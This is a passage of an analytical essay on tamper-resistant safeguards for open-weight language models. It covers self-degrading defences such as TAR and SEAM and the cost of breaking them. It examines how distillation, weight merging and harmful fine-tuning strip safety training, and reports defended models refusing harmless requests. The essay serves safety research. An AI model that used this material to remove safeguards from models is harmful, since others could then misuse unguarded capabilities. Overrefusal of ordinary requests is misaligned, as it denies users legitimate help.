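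The argument is strongest for accidental loss of safeguards, where nobody searches for the best attack, and Hossain and colleagues found some support for it. The weakened attack that Booster resisted on Qwen3-8B used short training and a small share of harmful data, so it is closer to an ordinary user's careless fine-tuning than to a deliberate attack. Another defence, CRL, lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, although it made no difference after malicious attacks. But RepNoise lost much of its protection after training on 100 harmless examples, so developers can't assume that a defence built against attackers will also prevent accidents.

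Against deliberate misuse, the case for delay depends on how long the delay lasts and what others do with the time. The essay presents safeguards as a way to gain a few years in which to deploy other protections. Suppose the aim is to keep the price of removing a safeguard above a budget B for t years, while the cost of computing falls by a factor r each year. The price today must then be at least

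B · rᵗ.

The essay uses two values of r, the factor by which costs fall each year. Better hardware alone gives about 1.4, and adding better algorithms gives about 4.2, although algorithmic progress comes in jumps and is hard to extrapolate. For the cost of removal to stay above $10,000 for three years, it would have to be about $27,000 today in the first case and $740,000 in the second. The attack on filtered models costs an estimated $200, which is about 140 times too little in the first case and 3,700 times too little in the second.

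Larger models might close part of this gap. The essay assumes, for the sake of calculation, that the cost of removal grows with the number of weights N as

C = C₀ · (N/N₀)ᵏ,

where C₀ is the cost at a known size N₀, here $200 at seven billion weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, k would have to be about 2.1 with hardware progress alone and about 3.6 with both kinds. If the cost only grew in proportion to size (k = 1), it would be $2,000. Growth might even be slower than that, because larger models learn from fewer examples. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments with filtered documents, the largest model needed slightly less retraining text than the smallest one, though each token costs more to process in a bigger model.

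No safeguard can cost an attacker more than training an equivalent model from scratch, and that cost is also falling. For biological weapons, computing may be a small part of the total cost. The essay points out that someone who can pay for laboratory work may not be deterred by a $10,000 bill for removing a model's safeguards.

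## Distillation and merging

The third premise in the argument for coupling is that the safeguard holds for every kind of derivative, including distilled and merged models. Developers design self-degrading models to fail under further training, but distillation does not change the protected weights, and merging often involves no training.

### What a student copies

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of the original (the teacher). At each position in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token a probability p_T and the student gives it a probability p_S. Training lowers the gap between them, usually measured as

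Σ p_T log(p_T / p_S),

which is zero when the two agree on every token. Only the teacher's outputs enter this formula.

A coupling, by contrast, concerns how a model's outputs would change if someone changed its weights, and the outputs at release don't determine that. Spectral deformation is the clearest case, since a student learns from practically the same outputs whether its teacher is the deformed model or the original. SEAM's opposed gradients also depend on the model's particular weights, and a student has its own weights and gradients.

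In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that separates the effect of a model's outputs from the effect of its starting weights. They trained one model of 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second on the English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students matched the teacher almost perfectly. But when the researchers fine-tuned the teacher and both students on Korean for 500 steps, the student that had started from the bilingual weights learned it much faster than the other two models, which learned at about the same speed. An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division in place of Korean, gave the same result.

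Two models with nearly identical outputs can respond very differently to further training. Lee and colleagues studied hidden knowledge, and nobody seems to have run the same test on a self-degrading model. Still, there is no obvious reason why a trap hidden in the weights would pass to a student that starts from random weights.

Distillation can pass on safeguards that are visible in the teacher's outputs. If the prompts include harmful requests, the student learns the teacher's refusals too. SDD might partly carry over, because it protects the model by giving fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful questions. Token Buncher's scrambled token rankings might also carry over if the student copies the full probabilities. But whoever does the distilling chooses the prompts, and a student that never sees a harmful request learns the teacher's ordinary abilities without its safeguards or its hidden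 harmful knowledge. Someone who wanted to misuse the student would have to add that knowledge by fine-tuning, but the teacher's trap against this would probably be gone.

### Leaving suppressed abilities behind

Distillation can also strengthen a safeguard, because a model's hidden properties don't transfer to the student. Lee and colleagues used three existing unlearning methods to suppress a model's ability in either Korean or multiplication and division, then distilled each suppressed model into a randomly initialized one. The students learned the abilities their teachers displayed. When trained on the suppressed abilities, they learned them much more slowly than the teachers did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The developer needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires judging all of it.

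The quality of the teacher affects how well the distilled student resists relearning. In arithmetic, the unlearning method RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. A method that maximises entropy left a teacher with 80% and 1.3%, and that teacher's student resisted relearning better.

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed model,

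(1 − α) · θ_suppressed + αβN,

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the original to replace and β scales the noise. With α at zero the student is the suppressed model itself, and with α and β both at one it starts from random weights. Raising α made relearning slower and distillation more expensive. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation.

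The results were less clear on a real model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. With α at 0.25, it relearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity more slowly than it did after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was about 4.9% lower on average, and other methods had a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues blame too little distillation, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the model's pretraining data.

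A student made this way resembles a filtered model, so its safeguard is durable but not coupled to its other abilities.

### Why threat models leave distillation out

Rosati and colleagues note that research on open-weight safety usually leaves out attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch or distil one. These attackers can build a comparable model without altering the protected weights, so a defence built into those weights can't stop them.

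The exclusion is reasonable if the student starts from random weights, since Lee and colleagues' strongest setting still needed most of the computation of a full training run. But many students are already pretrained, such as Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B in *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026). Distillation then has to transfer only what the teacher can do and the student can't, which should take far less computation. The attacker also gains less, because the student's starting weights already supply most of its ability.

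### Teachers that spoil their students

Some developers have tried to make models that can't be copied this way, mostly to protect their commercial value. *Undistillable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea with the "nasty teacher", an image classifier that performs normally but misleads any student trained on its outputs. A classifier's probabilities for the wrong classes carry useful information, for instance that a picture of a dog looks a little like a cat. Ma and colleagues trained the teacher to keep choosing the right class while making its full set of probabilities as different as possible from a normal model's. The altered probabilities had several peaks, often on unrelated classes.

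The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The nasty teacher itself scored 77.42%, compared with 77.44% for the normal one.

| Student network | No teacher | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.2% | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 69.1% | 73.1% | 3.5% |
| ResNet-18 (same design as the teacher) | 77.4% | 79.0% | 74.8% |

Across all the experiments, students of nasty teachers were between 1.7 and 67.6 percentage points less accurate than the same networks trained without a teacher. Small networks lost the most accuracy. The students also had the correct labels, so an attacker in this position would have gotten a more accurate model by training on the labels alone.

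The next year, Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) got around this protection in *Distilling the Undistillable*, increasing what students learned from nasty teachers by up to 68.63% on standard datasets. They also proposed an improved defence. Nasty teachers are also poorly suited to open-weight models, because Ma and colleagues intended them for models that users can query but not inspect. They found that training mainly changed the last layer. The activations just before it separated the classes much as a normal model's did, and anyone with the weights can read those activations.

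*Distillation Traps and Guards* applies the idea to language models. It calibrates Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B to be either easier or harder to distil, and reports that students of the harder versions were misled. The teachers' own scores barely suffered, with all seven reported for Qwen3-8B staying within 0.03 of the original on a 0-to-1 scale. Given what happened to nasty teachers, outside attacks will be a better test than the developers' own. Even if the method holds, it would also block distillation for harmless purposes, one of the main reasons people want large open-weight models.

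### Averaging weights

The simplest merge averages the weights of several models. If all of them began as the same pretrained model θ₀, each can be written as θ₀ + τᵢ, where τᵢ is the change that its fine-tuning made. The merged model is

θ₀ + Σ sᵢτᵢ,

where sᵢ sets how much of each change to include. With N models and every sᵢ equal to 1/N, this is the plain average. Developers use merging in their own products. The technical report on Cohere's language model *Command A* (2025) describes teams training separate expert models and merging them into one, which runs faster than several models side by side.

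Averaging can work because fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. Models with the same ancestor usually stay in the same low-loss region, so the points between them tend to have low loss too. But *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) tested all 2,415 pairs among 70 image models and found that many merges did worse than the models they combined on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images. Only pairs whose weight changes pointed in similar directions improved on both.

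Averaging might also weaken a trap. Suppose a developer made an ordinary model θ₀ self-degrading by adding a change τ. Averaging the two models gives θ₀ + τ/2, which contains half of the protective change. How well the trap would then work is unknown, but Kuo and colleagues found that TAR's and SEAM's protection doesn't extend to changes made without training, which is a reason to doubt that it would hold.

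### Safeguards in merged models

Merging models seems to preserve refusal when all the original models refuse harmful requests. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports on all ten pairwise merges of five task-specific models. The merged models complied with almost none of the harmful requests in AdvBench, though they inherited vulnerabilities to adversarial prompts from the pretrained model that all five were built on.

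Merging a safeguarded model with one that lacks the safeguard can weaken that protection. Hammoud and colleagues make this point in the title of their 2024 paper, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their own base models in varying proportions. As the base model's share grew, the merged models became less safe on a test of toxic text, levelling off at about the base model's score. Their scores on the WMDP questions, which test hazardous knowledge, hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%.

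The paper argues that such merges add no risk, because the base model is already public and a merge must be at least as safe as the base. The base is public only if the developer releases it alongside the protected model, in which case attackers can more easily use the base than make a merge. Merges in general can also be less safe than the models they combine. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) found that an attacker can prepare models that refuse harmful requests individually but, once merged, give harmful answers up to 85.4% of the time.

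Merging can also restore safeguards. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, made specialist models safer while keeping them useful by combining the weight changes from specialist training with those from safety training. *SafeMERGE* merges in layers from a safety-trained model only where fine-tuning has moved a layer away from safe behaviour. *AlignMerge* (2025) constrains the merge itself, after finding that ordinary merging occasionally produced borderline answers that toxicity classifiers did not flag. These methods help people who want to keep the safeguards, but the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the same arithmetic can remove safety training. It also lists keeping medical models safe through merging as an open problem.

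### Models that fail when merged

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unmerging*, try to prevent merging by moving a model's weights far from those of its relatives without changing its outputs. For example, 2 × 3 and 20 × 0.3 both equal 6, but averaging the pairs gives 11 and 1.65, whose product is about 18. Their method, MergeLock, moves the attention weights of a finished model using random matrices that cancel each other out. The developer can keep the matrices as a secret key and share them with people who have permission to merge.

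In their main experiment, Wang, Yang and colleagues merged a classifier trained on one image collection, SUN397, with each of seven others. Average accuracy was 78.1% without protection, 3.8% with MergeLock and 5.9% with PaRaMS, an older method that reorders and rescales weights. They then simulated an attacker who realigns the two models' weights before merging. Accuracy recovered to 77.8% with PaRaMS but only to 5.4% with MergeLock. MergeLock protected some other pairs less well, and one recovered to 60.8%, compared with 96.1% without protection. The researchers assumed that the attacker had no training data, and they left large language models for future work.

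MergeLock has to transform a complete model, so it doesn't suit the small adapter files that many people share. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, build the protection into the fine-tuning instead. Their method, TRAP², relies on the fact that averaging N models multiplies each one's change τ by 1/N. Let L(s) be the loss when τ is multiplied by s. Training then minimises

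L(1) − λ · average of w(s) · L(s) over values of s other than 1,

where λ and w(s) are weights. The model learns to work at full strength and fail at any other.

On eight image tasks, models protected this way were as accurate as ordinary ones when used alone, at 88.1% on average. Jang and colleagues then merged one protected adapter with seven unprotected ones, using 13 combinations of merging methods and searching for the best value of s each time. Accuracy was between 23% and 42%, below the 42.5% of the original model without fine-tuning. Merges without a protected adapter reached 48% to 55%. The pattern was the same for two larger or differently designed image models. In a small test on Llama-3.1-8B with mathematics problems, accuracy also collapsed after merging with a protected adapter.

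The protection weakened but did not disappear when the attacker had data for the tasks. Fine-tuning the merged model raised accuracy to 45.5% with TRAP² and 56.9% without it, and a method that learns how to combine the models reached 49.2% with TRAP² and 73.8% without it. TRAP² also assumes that all the models share the same base, and the developer has to tune λ separately for each dataset.

MergeLock and TRAP² make a merged model lose general ability, which resembles coupling. But the loss happens whether or not the merge weakens a safeguard, so merging two well-behaved models does just as much damage. Like spectral deformation, these methods block harmless uses along with harmful ones, and their developers present them mainly as a way to control how others reuse their work. A version suited to coupling would have to let safe merges succeed, which neither paper attempts.

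Neither method should stop distillation, because a protected model used alone gives normal outputs for a student to copy. Nasty teachers disturb the outputs but leave most of the weights close to normal, so they probably don't prevent merging by averaging. To cover both routes, a developer would have to combine the two kinds of protection with a defence against harmful fine-tuning, and show that none weakens the others.

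## What the defences cost users, and whether developers adopt them

A self-degrading model is meant to lose capability only when someone attacks it, but any damage the defence did before release affects everyone who downloads it. The fourth premise is that users and developers will accept that damage.

### Capability before any attack

The scores below come from models that nobody had yet attacked. Each method's developers measured some of the scores, and other research groups measured the rest.

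| Defence and model | Test | Without defence | With defence | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, Llama-3-8B | MMLU subjects outside the hazardous field, average of three versions | 67.9% | 57.3% | Developers |
| TAR, Llama-3-8B | MT-Bench, conversation graded out of ten | 8.1 | 6.3 | Developers |
| TAR, Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 68.0% | 47.4% | Kuo and colleagues |
| SEAM, Llama-2-7B | Average of four tests | 51.6% | 50.8% | Developers |
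| SEAM, Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 68.0% | 63.0% | Kuo and colleagues |
| VAA, Zephyr-7B | Average of four tests | 66.4% | 42.5% | Zloczower and colleagues |

Hossain and colleagues reject an attack if it lowers the model's score by more than a tenth. By the same standard, TAR and VAA damage the model too much before anyone attacks it. TAR lowered scores by an average of 10.6 points, or 16% of the original score, in its developers' tests, and by 30% in Kuo and colleagues' version. VAA lowered Zephyr's score by 36%. Only SEAM stays within the limit, with a loss of 2% by its developers' measurement and 7% by the independent one.

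Qi and colleagues confirmed the developers' figure for TAR, finding almost the same gap on MMLU in the released biology model. But they also showed that the MMLU average hides the model's near-total loss of ability in school mathematics. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that TAR largely preserved the model's ordinary abilities, and that its conversation score of 6.3 still beats some fairly capable open-weight models. For a user, the relevant comparison is the undefended Llama model, which scores 8.1 and is just as easy to download.

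More than half of the accuracy loss in TAR's biology version comes from its first phase, which installs an ordinary safeguard before the simulated attacks begin. The first phase lowered accuracy on the retained subjects from 67.3% to 59.7%, and the second lowered it to 54.7%. The unlearning method RMU, which does a similar job to the first phase, lost only 1.5 points, so a better first phase might reduce this loss.

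The independent figures have weaknesses too. Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of both defences. They trained SEAM on different data than its developers did and for 2,000 steps, four times as long, which may explain part of the larger loss. Their results still show what happens when someone other than the developers applies the method, as a company adopting it would. For VAA, Zloczower and colleagues chose the settings partly based on scores on the same 600 questions they later used to measure capability. This would tend to inflate the defended model's score, so the real loss on Zephyr could be even larger.

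### Refusing harmless requests

Kuo and colleagues also measured how well the defended models followed ordinary instructions. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", and scored answers by their overlap with reference answers. The undefended Llama-3.1-8B refused 0.1% of harmless requests, compared with 2.6% for SEAM and 2.4% for TAR. TAR had a larger effect on small models. It raised the refusal rate of a one-billion-weight Llama model from 0.5% to 5.4% and lowered its overlap score from 29.0 to 22.9. SEAM lowered overlap scores by less than a point at every model size.

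Wang and colleagues found the opposite for SEAM. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the SEAM model refused 16%, compared with 24% for the undefended model. Both findings could be right, because a model can refuse fewer questions of this kind while refusing a few more everyday requests. The two groups also trained SEAM on different data.

No single defence covers every way of making a derivative, so a developer would probably have to combine several, and the effect of each on users can depend on the others. Kuo and colleagues built a defence against abliteration and added it to three versions of the one-billion-weight Gemma 3 model. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11% in the version with no other defence and from 3% to 9% in the SEAM version, but fell from 13.5% to 5% in the TAR version.

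### Fine-tuning for honest purposes

SEAM's developers fine-tuned their Llama-2 model on four ordinary tasks, and the results were close to those of the undefended model.

| Task | Undefended, after fine-tuning | SEAM, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Sorting news articles by topic | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| School mathematics | 18.8% | 17.3% |
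| Following general instructions | 40.4% | 43.7% |

The evidence for TAR is weaker. Its biology version learned economics, as described earlier. So did its chemistry version, whose accuracy on economics questions rose from 58.6% to 62.8% while its accuracy on hazardous chemistry stayed near guessing. But Tamirisa and colleagues did not put an undefended model through the same training, so we can't tell whether TAR models learn as much as ordinary ones. They also used a learning rate of only 0.000002, a tenth of the rate in the 1,000-step attack they used to show TAR's resistance, and a user who trains at a higher rate might get a different result.

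The tasks in these experiments are unrelated to the forbidden material. Spectral deformation and the defences against merging do worse because they also block harmless changes.

### Innocent data that resembles harmful data

A self-degrading model is riskier for people whose legitimate work is closely related to the restricted subject. A hospital might fine-tune a model on infectious disease reports, or a security firm on descriptions of malware. If their data shifts the weights in the same direction as an attacker's would, their model would get worse and they might not know why.

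For SEAM, a short calculation shows how much harmful text such data can contain before the trap begins to work. Suppose a share p of the user's gradient resembles the gradient on harmful answers, g_h, and the rest resembles the gradient on ordinary tasks, g_c. Each step then follows

−h [p · g_h + (1 − p) · g_c].

With the lengths and angle from the earlier worked example (lengths 2 and 1, cosine −0.5), the ordinary loss changes by about

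−h (1 − 2p).

The model therefore keeps improving on ordinary tasks until more than half of the gradient is harmful. If the two gradients were exactly opposed, the threshold would be a third. This calculation covers only one small step, but it fits the earlier mixed-data experiment, in which SEAM's capability held steady with up to 20% harmful examples. Wang and colleagues describe a gentle decline as the harmful share grew, but their figures show none.

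This tolerance protects honest users, but attackers can exploit it by adding ordinary data to their harmful examples. A developer who makes the trap more sensitive to stop them would also catch more honest users. There may be a setting that separates the two groups, but the developer may not be able to tell from the training data alone which group someone belongs to.

Wang and colleagues also ran the mixed-data experiment at a fairly low learning rate, 0.00005. Even purely harmful data had left capability above 40% at that rate, but the model collapsed at 0.0001, so a test of accidental triggering should include the higher rate.

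Their test with innocent data that looks harmful has a similar weakness. They fine-tuned both models on 2,000 sensitive but harmless prompts, paired with answers written by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. SEAM's capability then rose from 50.8% to 52.4%, and it wrongly refused 8% of XSTest's harmless questions, down from 16%. It still refused 98% of the unsafe ones, whereas the undefended model's rate fell from 100% to 90%. This is a good result for honest users, and the best evidence there is that harmless training doesn't trigger the trap. However, the researchers used LoRA, and LoRA attacks with openly harmful data had also left most of the model's capability intact. The hospital might still break its model by retraining all the weights.

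TAR carries a similar risk. Tamirisa and colleagues leave it to users to keep hazardous material out of their data, and concede that this could make the method harder to use. Checking the data would be difficult. When O'Brien and colleagues searched ordinary pretraining documents for biology terms, they flagged about 8% of them, many of which were harmless. A small company adapting a model to its own documents is unlikely to check them.

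### What developers report doing

Casper and colleagues looked for evidence that developers use such methods. In October 2025 they took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released general-purpose models that year, and read the technical reports for each one's most popular model. These included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. None of the reports mentioned tamper-resistance training or staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually before publishing the weights. Only the gpt-oss documentation described tests of what the model could do after tampering.

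Six of the ten reports mentioned choosing or filtering data for safety, with coverage ranging from a sentence to a dedicated section. Some of these passages discussed data for later safety training, which does much less for durability than filtering the pretraining text. Casper and colleagues also checked six image and video generators commonly used to make deepfakes, and found no mention of tamper resistance or tampering tests either.

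Casper and colleagues suggest that developers who don't mention the techniques may not be using them, may be using them without saying so, or may be waiting for methods that work. The survey stops in October 2025, so it doesn't cover models released since. Some defended models are public, but the five that Hossain and colleagues tested came from research groups that had modified Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

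Researchers expect much more of developers than this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats greater tamper resistance as a key goal for open-weight models and argues that assessing a model's worst-case risk requires testing it after malicious fine-tuning.

### The gpt-oss tests

OpenAI ran that kind of test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace and colleagues, describes how OpenAI's researchers acted as attackers and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They used reinforcement learning with access to a web browser for biology, and trained the model on hacking challenges for cybersecurity. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. OpenAI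 cited these results among its reasons for releasing gpt-oss.

These tests measure how dangerous a tampered model is but don't prevent tampering. They can even replace a defence, because a developer has little reason to add a safeguard that makes its model less capable if the worst version anyone can make is no more dangerous than models already available. But that argument gets weaker as models improve. Casper and colleagues put open-weight models only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones, and developers of closed models have been warning that their models are approaching dangerous thresholds. A test can also underestimate the danger, since a company that tries only a few attacks may miss one that works better.

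Filtering worked less well for gpt-oss than for O'Brien and colleagues' models. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues tried one form of it and found it ineffective, which suggests that the details of the filter matter a lot.

### Incentives

Legal liability is one reason a company might adopt a defence. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that tort law already requires AI developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, so a company whose model is easy to adapt for dangerous uses could be liable. They are machine learning researchers and cite no case to support this. The harm is easy to foresee, since people have already fine-tuned thousands of models to disable their safeguards. It would be harder to show that leaving out a defence was unreasonable, because a company could point to the independent tests in which most defences failed. Liability would become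 a stronger incentive if a defence with few drawbacks held up in such tests.

Casper and colleagues give the risk of a public or political backlash against open-weight models as another reason developers may want to invest in safeguards, but they consider the incentives for private companies limited. A defence withstands only a certain amount of effort from attackers, so investing in one is risky and the reward is modest. The public gets most of the benefit, while the company pays for the training and publishes a model with lower scores. SEAM's gradient term alone tripled the time needed to apply the defence, though a developer has to apply it only once. If the defence later fails, the company can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

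Companies also release weights so that others will adapt them, and the defences could discourage this. A business choosing between several similar models might avoid one with even a small risk of breaking during fine-tuning, and it would have no simple way to check for that risk beforehand. The model's developer might see only complaints that the model trains badly.

Outside testing could reduce some of this uncertainty, but Casper and colleagues say that some major open-weight developers hinder good-faith safety research with legal terms or technical obstacles. They also warn that without common tampering tests, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well only on tests the developers choose.

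Several companies, including Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA, have instead published separate models that screen requests or answers for harmful content. These tools don't reduce the main model's capabilities or interfere with fine-tuning, but anyone who wants a model without safeguards can choose not to install them.

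## Would coupled safeguards change which derivatives spread?

Even if a coupling held under attack, covered every way of making a derivative and placed little burden on users, people might keep copying unguarded derivatives. The fifth premise holds only if losing the safeguard reduces a derivative's popularity by more than the demand for models that refuse nothing increases it.

### Selection among derivatives

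Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in copying, and derivatives have all of these. Some refuse harmful requests and others comply. A fine-tuned derivative starts from its parent's weights, so it tends to keep the parent's safeguards unless fine-tuning disturbs them. People download, adapt and share some derivatives far more than others. Over time the mix shifts towards the types that people copy most, even if nobody intends it.

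When a safeguard is separable from a model's capabilities, users who want answers the original refuses can switch to an unguarded derivative and lose almost nothing, though a company that serves the public may still prefer the original. When the safeguard is coupled to those capabilities, removing it makes the derivative weaker, so fewer people should want to copy it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

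The numbers below are invented. They show how the parts of the argument fit together, and none of them is an estimate.

Suppose that people copy derivatives in rounds. Guarded derivatives have a fitness of 1, so each leaves one copy per round on average, but 2% of those copies lose the safeguard, by accident or on purpose. Unguarded derivatives have a fitness of 1.05 because of the extra demand. If G and U are the numbers of guarded and unguarded derivatives, the next round has

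G(next) = 0.98 · G

U(next) = 1.05 · U + 0.02 · G.

Only the ratio between guarded and unguarded derivatives matters, because fitness is relative. In a growing population, the numbers of both could rise while the guarded share fell.

If every derivative starts out guarded, guarded and unguarded derivatives are equally common after about 22 rounds. After 50 rounds about 10% are guarded, and the share keeps falling towards zero. Demand speeds up this decline, but even if unguarded derivatives had no advantage, guarded ones would lose 2% of their copies each round and never get any back.

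Now suppose that losing the safeguard also costs 0.25 of fitness, which lowers the fitness of unguarded derivatives from 1.05 to 0.80. The population then settles into a steady mix. In that mix the whole population has to grow at the same rate as its guarded part, which is 0.98 per round. If g is the guarded share,

g · 1 + (1 − g) · 0.80 = 0.98,

which gives g = 1 − 0.02/0.20 = 90%. Fresh losses keep supplying the other 10%, and these derivatives have also lost some of their general capability.

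Guarded derivatives persist in the long run only if the penalty for losing the safeguard is greater than the extra demand for unguarded derivatives (0.05 here) plus the rate at which derivatives lose the safeguard (0.02). At a penalty of 0.10, the guarded share settles at 60%, and at 0.08 it settles at 33%. If the coupling is so weak that the penalty is 0.07 or less, the guarded share falls to zero.

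### One variant that escapes

The steady 90% depends on every unguarded derivative paying the cost. Suppose instead that one person finds a way to remove the safeguard and keep the capability. This escaped variant has a fitness of 1.05, and at the start there is one copy of it for every 10,000 guarded derivatives. Each round, the ratio of escaped to guarded derivatives grows by a factor of

1.05 / 0.98 ≈ 1.071,

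so the two are equally common after

ln(10,000) / ln(1.071) ≈ 134 rounds.

The table shows the guarded share of all derivatives in each case.

| Round | No coupling | Coupling, no escape | Coupling, one escaped variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 91% | 91% |
| 50 | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 90% | 83% |
| 134 | Under 0.1% | 90% | 47% |
| 200 | Under 0.1% | 90% | 1% |

For the first 50 rounds, a coupling that has already failed looks almost the same as one that works, because escaped variants make up about 0.3% of all derivatives and a small survey would probably miss them. A high share of guarded derivatives soon after release is therefore weak evidence that the coupling will last.

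The penalty of 0.25 doesn't appear in the growth factor. Doubling it would not delay the escaped variant, because that variant avoids the penalty. The developer can gain time only by making escapes rarer, and gains little that way. Starting with one escaped copy per 100,000 guarded derivatives, rather than one per 10,000, adds 33 rounds. Preventing escapes entirely would help much more, but Hossain and colleagues obtained harmful and capable versions of all 21 models they attacked, which suggests that someone would find an escape early.

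### Free copying and rival models

The calculation assumes that a variant spreads in proportion to how common it already is, as a gene does. But people who want an unguarded model can search for one, and a host can serve the same file to one person or to a million at little extra cost. For these users, the 134 rounds could shrink to the time it takes for news of a good release to spread.

Because models can be copied freely, guarded and unguarded derivatives also hardly compete for space, so a guarded share of 90% is compatible with any number of unguarded models. That share would matter a great deal for accidents, since most people would be using a model that kept its safeguards. But someone planning deliberate misuse needs only one good unguarded model.

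That model need not come from the protected family. Suppose a rival developer releases an open-weight model that has separable safeguards but is less capable, so people value it slightly less. If the difference is worth 0.04 of fitness, the rival's unguarded derivatives have a fitness of 1.05 − 0.04 = 1.01 and outgrow the protected model's guarded derivatives, even though the coupling works perfectly. The guarded derivatives would stay ahead only if the difference were more than 0.07. The deterrent to going unguarded is therefore the smaller of two losses, the damage the coupling does and the gap between the protected model and the best unprotected substitute.

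A developer acting alone controls only how much capability a model loses when its safeguards are removed. The model's lead over rival models depends on what other developers release, and it shrinks as they catch up. It shrinks further if the defence itself reduces the model's capability before release.

Some users also value the absence of safeguards much more than others. Suppose that a tenth of users gain 0.40 of fitness from an unguarded model and the rest gain 0.01, which leaves the average close to 0.05. Suppose too that users copy only from others in their own group. In the small group, unguarded derivatives have a fitness of 1.40 − 0.25 = 1.15 and take over despite the coupling. In the large group, about 92% of derivatives stay guarded. The overall guarded share is above 80%, but the users who gain the most from an unguarded model all have one.

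Such users exist, but the evidence about them is anecdotal. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that several people on X said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography. It also reports that the Counter Extremism Project found a claim that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room had used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. In image generation, Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

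Sites that host models could hide or remove unguarded derivatives. This would lower the fitness of all of them, including the escaped variants that a coupling can't reach. In the calculation, a penalty of 0.10 on every unguarded derivative would hold the guarded share at 60% without any coupling. But the sites would have to recognise the derivatives, and their makers could move to another site.

### Linked traits in living cells

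Biologists have debated a similar idea since at least 2004. Many microbes cooperate, for example by releasing an enzyme that digests food for every cell nearby. A mutant that stops making the enzyme saves resources and still gets food, so such cheats should spread and cooperation collapse. Pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, might prevent this. If the gene for cooperating also does something the cell needs for itself, a mutant that loses it harms itself.

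Foster, Shaulsky and colleagues (2004), in *Pleiotropy as a mechanism to stabilize cooperation*, found an example in the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*. These amoebae gather into a single body, in which some cells die to form a stalk and the others become spores on top of it. Cells need a gene called *dimA* to respond to the chemical signal that makes them join the stalk. Mutants without *dimA* ignore the signal, so they should avoid the stalk and leave more spores. But when the researchers mixed these mutants with normal cells, the mutants were shut out of the spores and lost more than they gained by avoiding the stalk.

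The experiment shows that one way of cheating fails, but others may still work. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, a later study of the same species, reports that amoebae lost the ability to form fruiting bodies when they evolved among cells that were not close relatives. The *dimA* link evidently didn't protect cooperation under those conditions.

dos Santos, Ghoul and West (2018), in *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture*, tested the general argument with mathematics and simulations. In their model, a cell pays a cost c to make something worth b, which all N cells in its group share equally. Without any link to another trait, cooperation spreads when

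r · b(N − 1)/N > c − b/N,

where r measures how closely related the cells in a group are. The left side is the benefit to relatives, and the right side is the cost to the cell after it gets back its own share. If losing cooperation also means losing a private trait worth d, the right side falls by d. With N = 10, c = 0.1 and b = 0.5, for example, cooperation needs r to be above 0.11. Linked to a private trait worth more than 0.05, it spreads even among strangers.

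This result assumes that no mutation can break the link. Dos Santos and colleagues ran simulations in which mutations could break it, using the case most favourable to pleiotropy, where a cell without the private trait leaves no offspring. Even then, cooperation survived only under conditions where it would have survived without the link. One mutation separated the two traits, and a second removed cooperation but left the private trait intact. The resulting cheats took over, as the escaped variant does in the calculation above. The researchers also cite an experiment in which the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* rewired its genes so that it stopped cooperating but kept the private trait.

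They found that a link delays cheats even when it can't stop them, because a cell needs two mutations to escape instead of one. A permanent link preserves any trait, including one that harms both the cell and its neighbours. Likewise, a developer who could make a permanent coupling in an AI model could use it to protect a refusal to help build weapons, but also political censorship or a preference for the company's own products.

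### Replies to the sceptics

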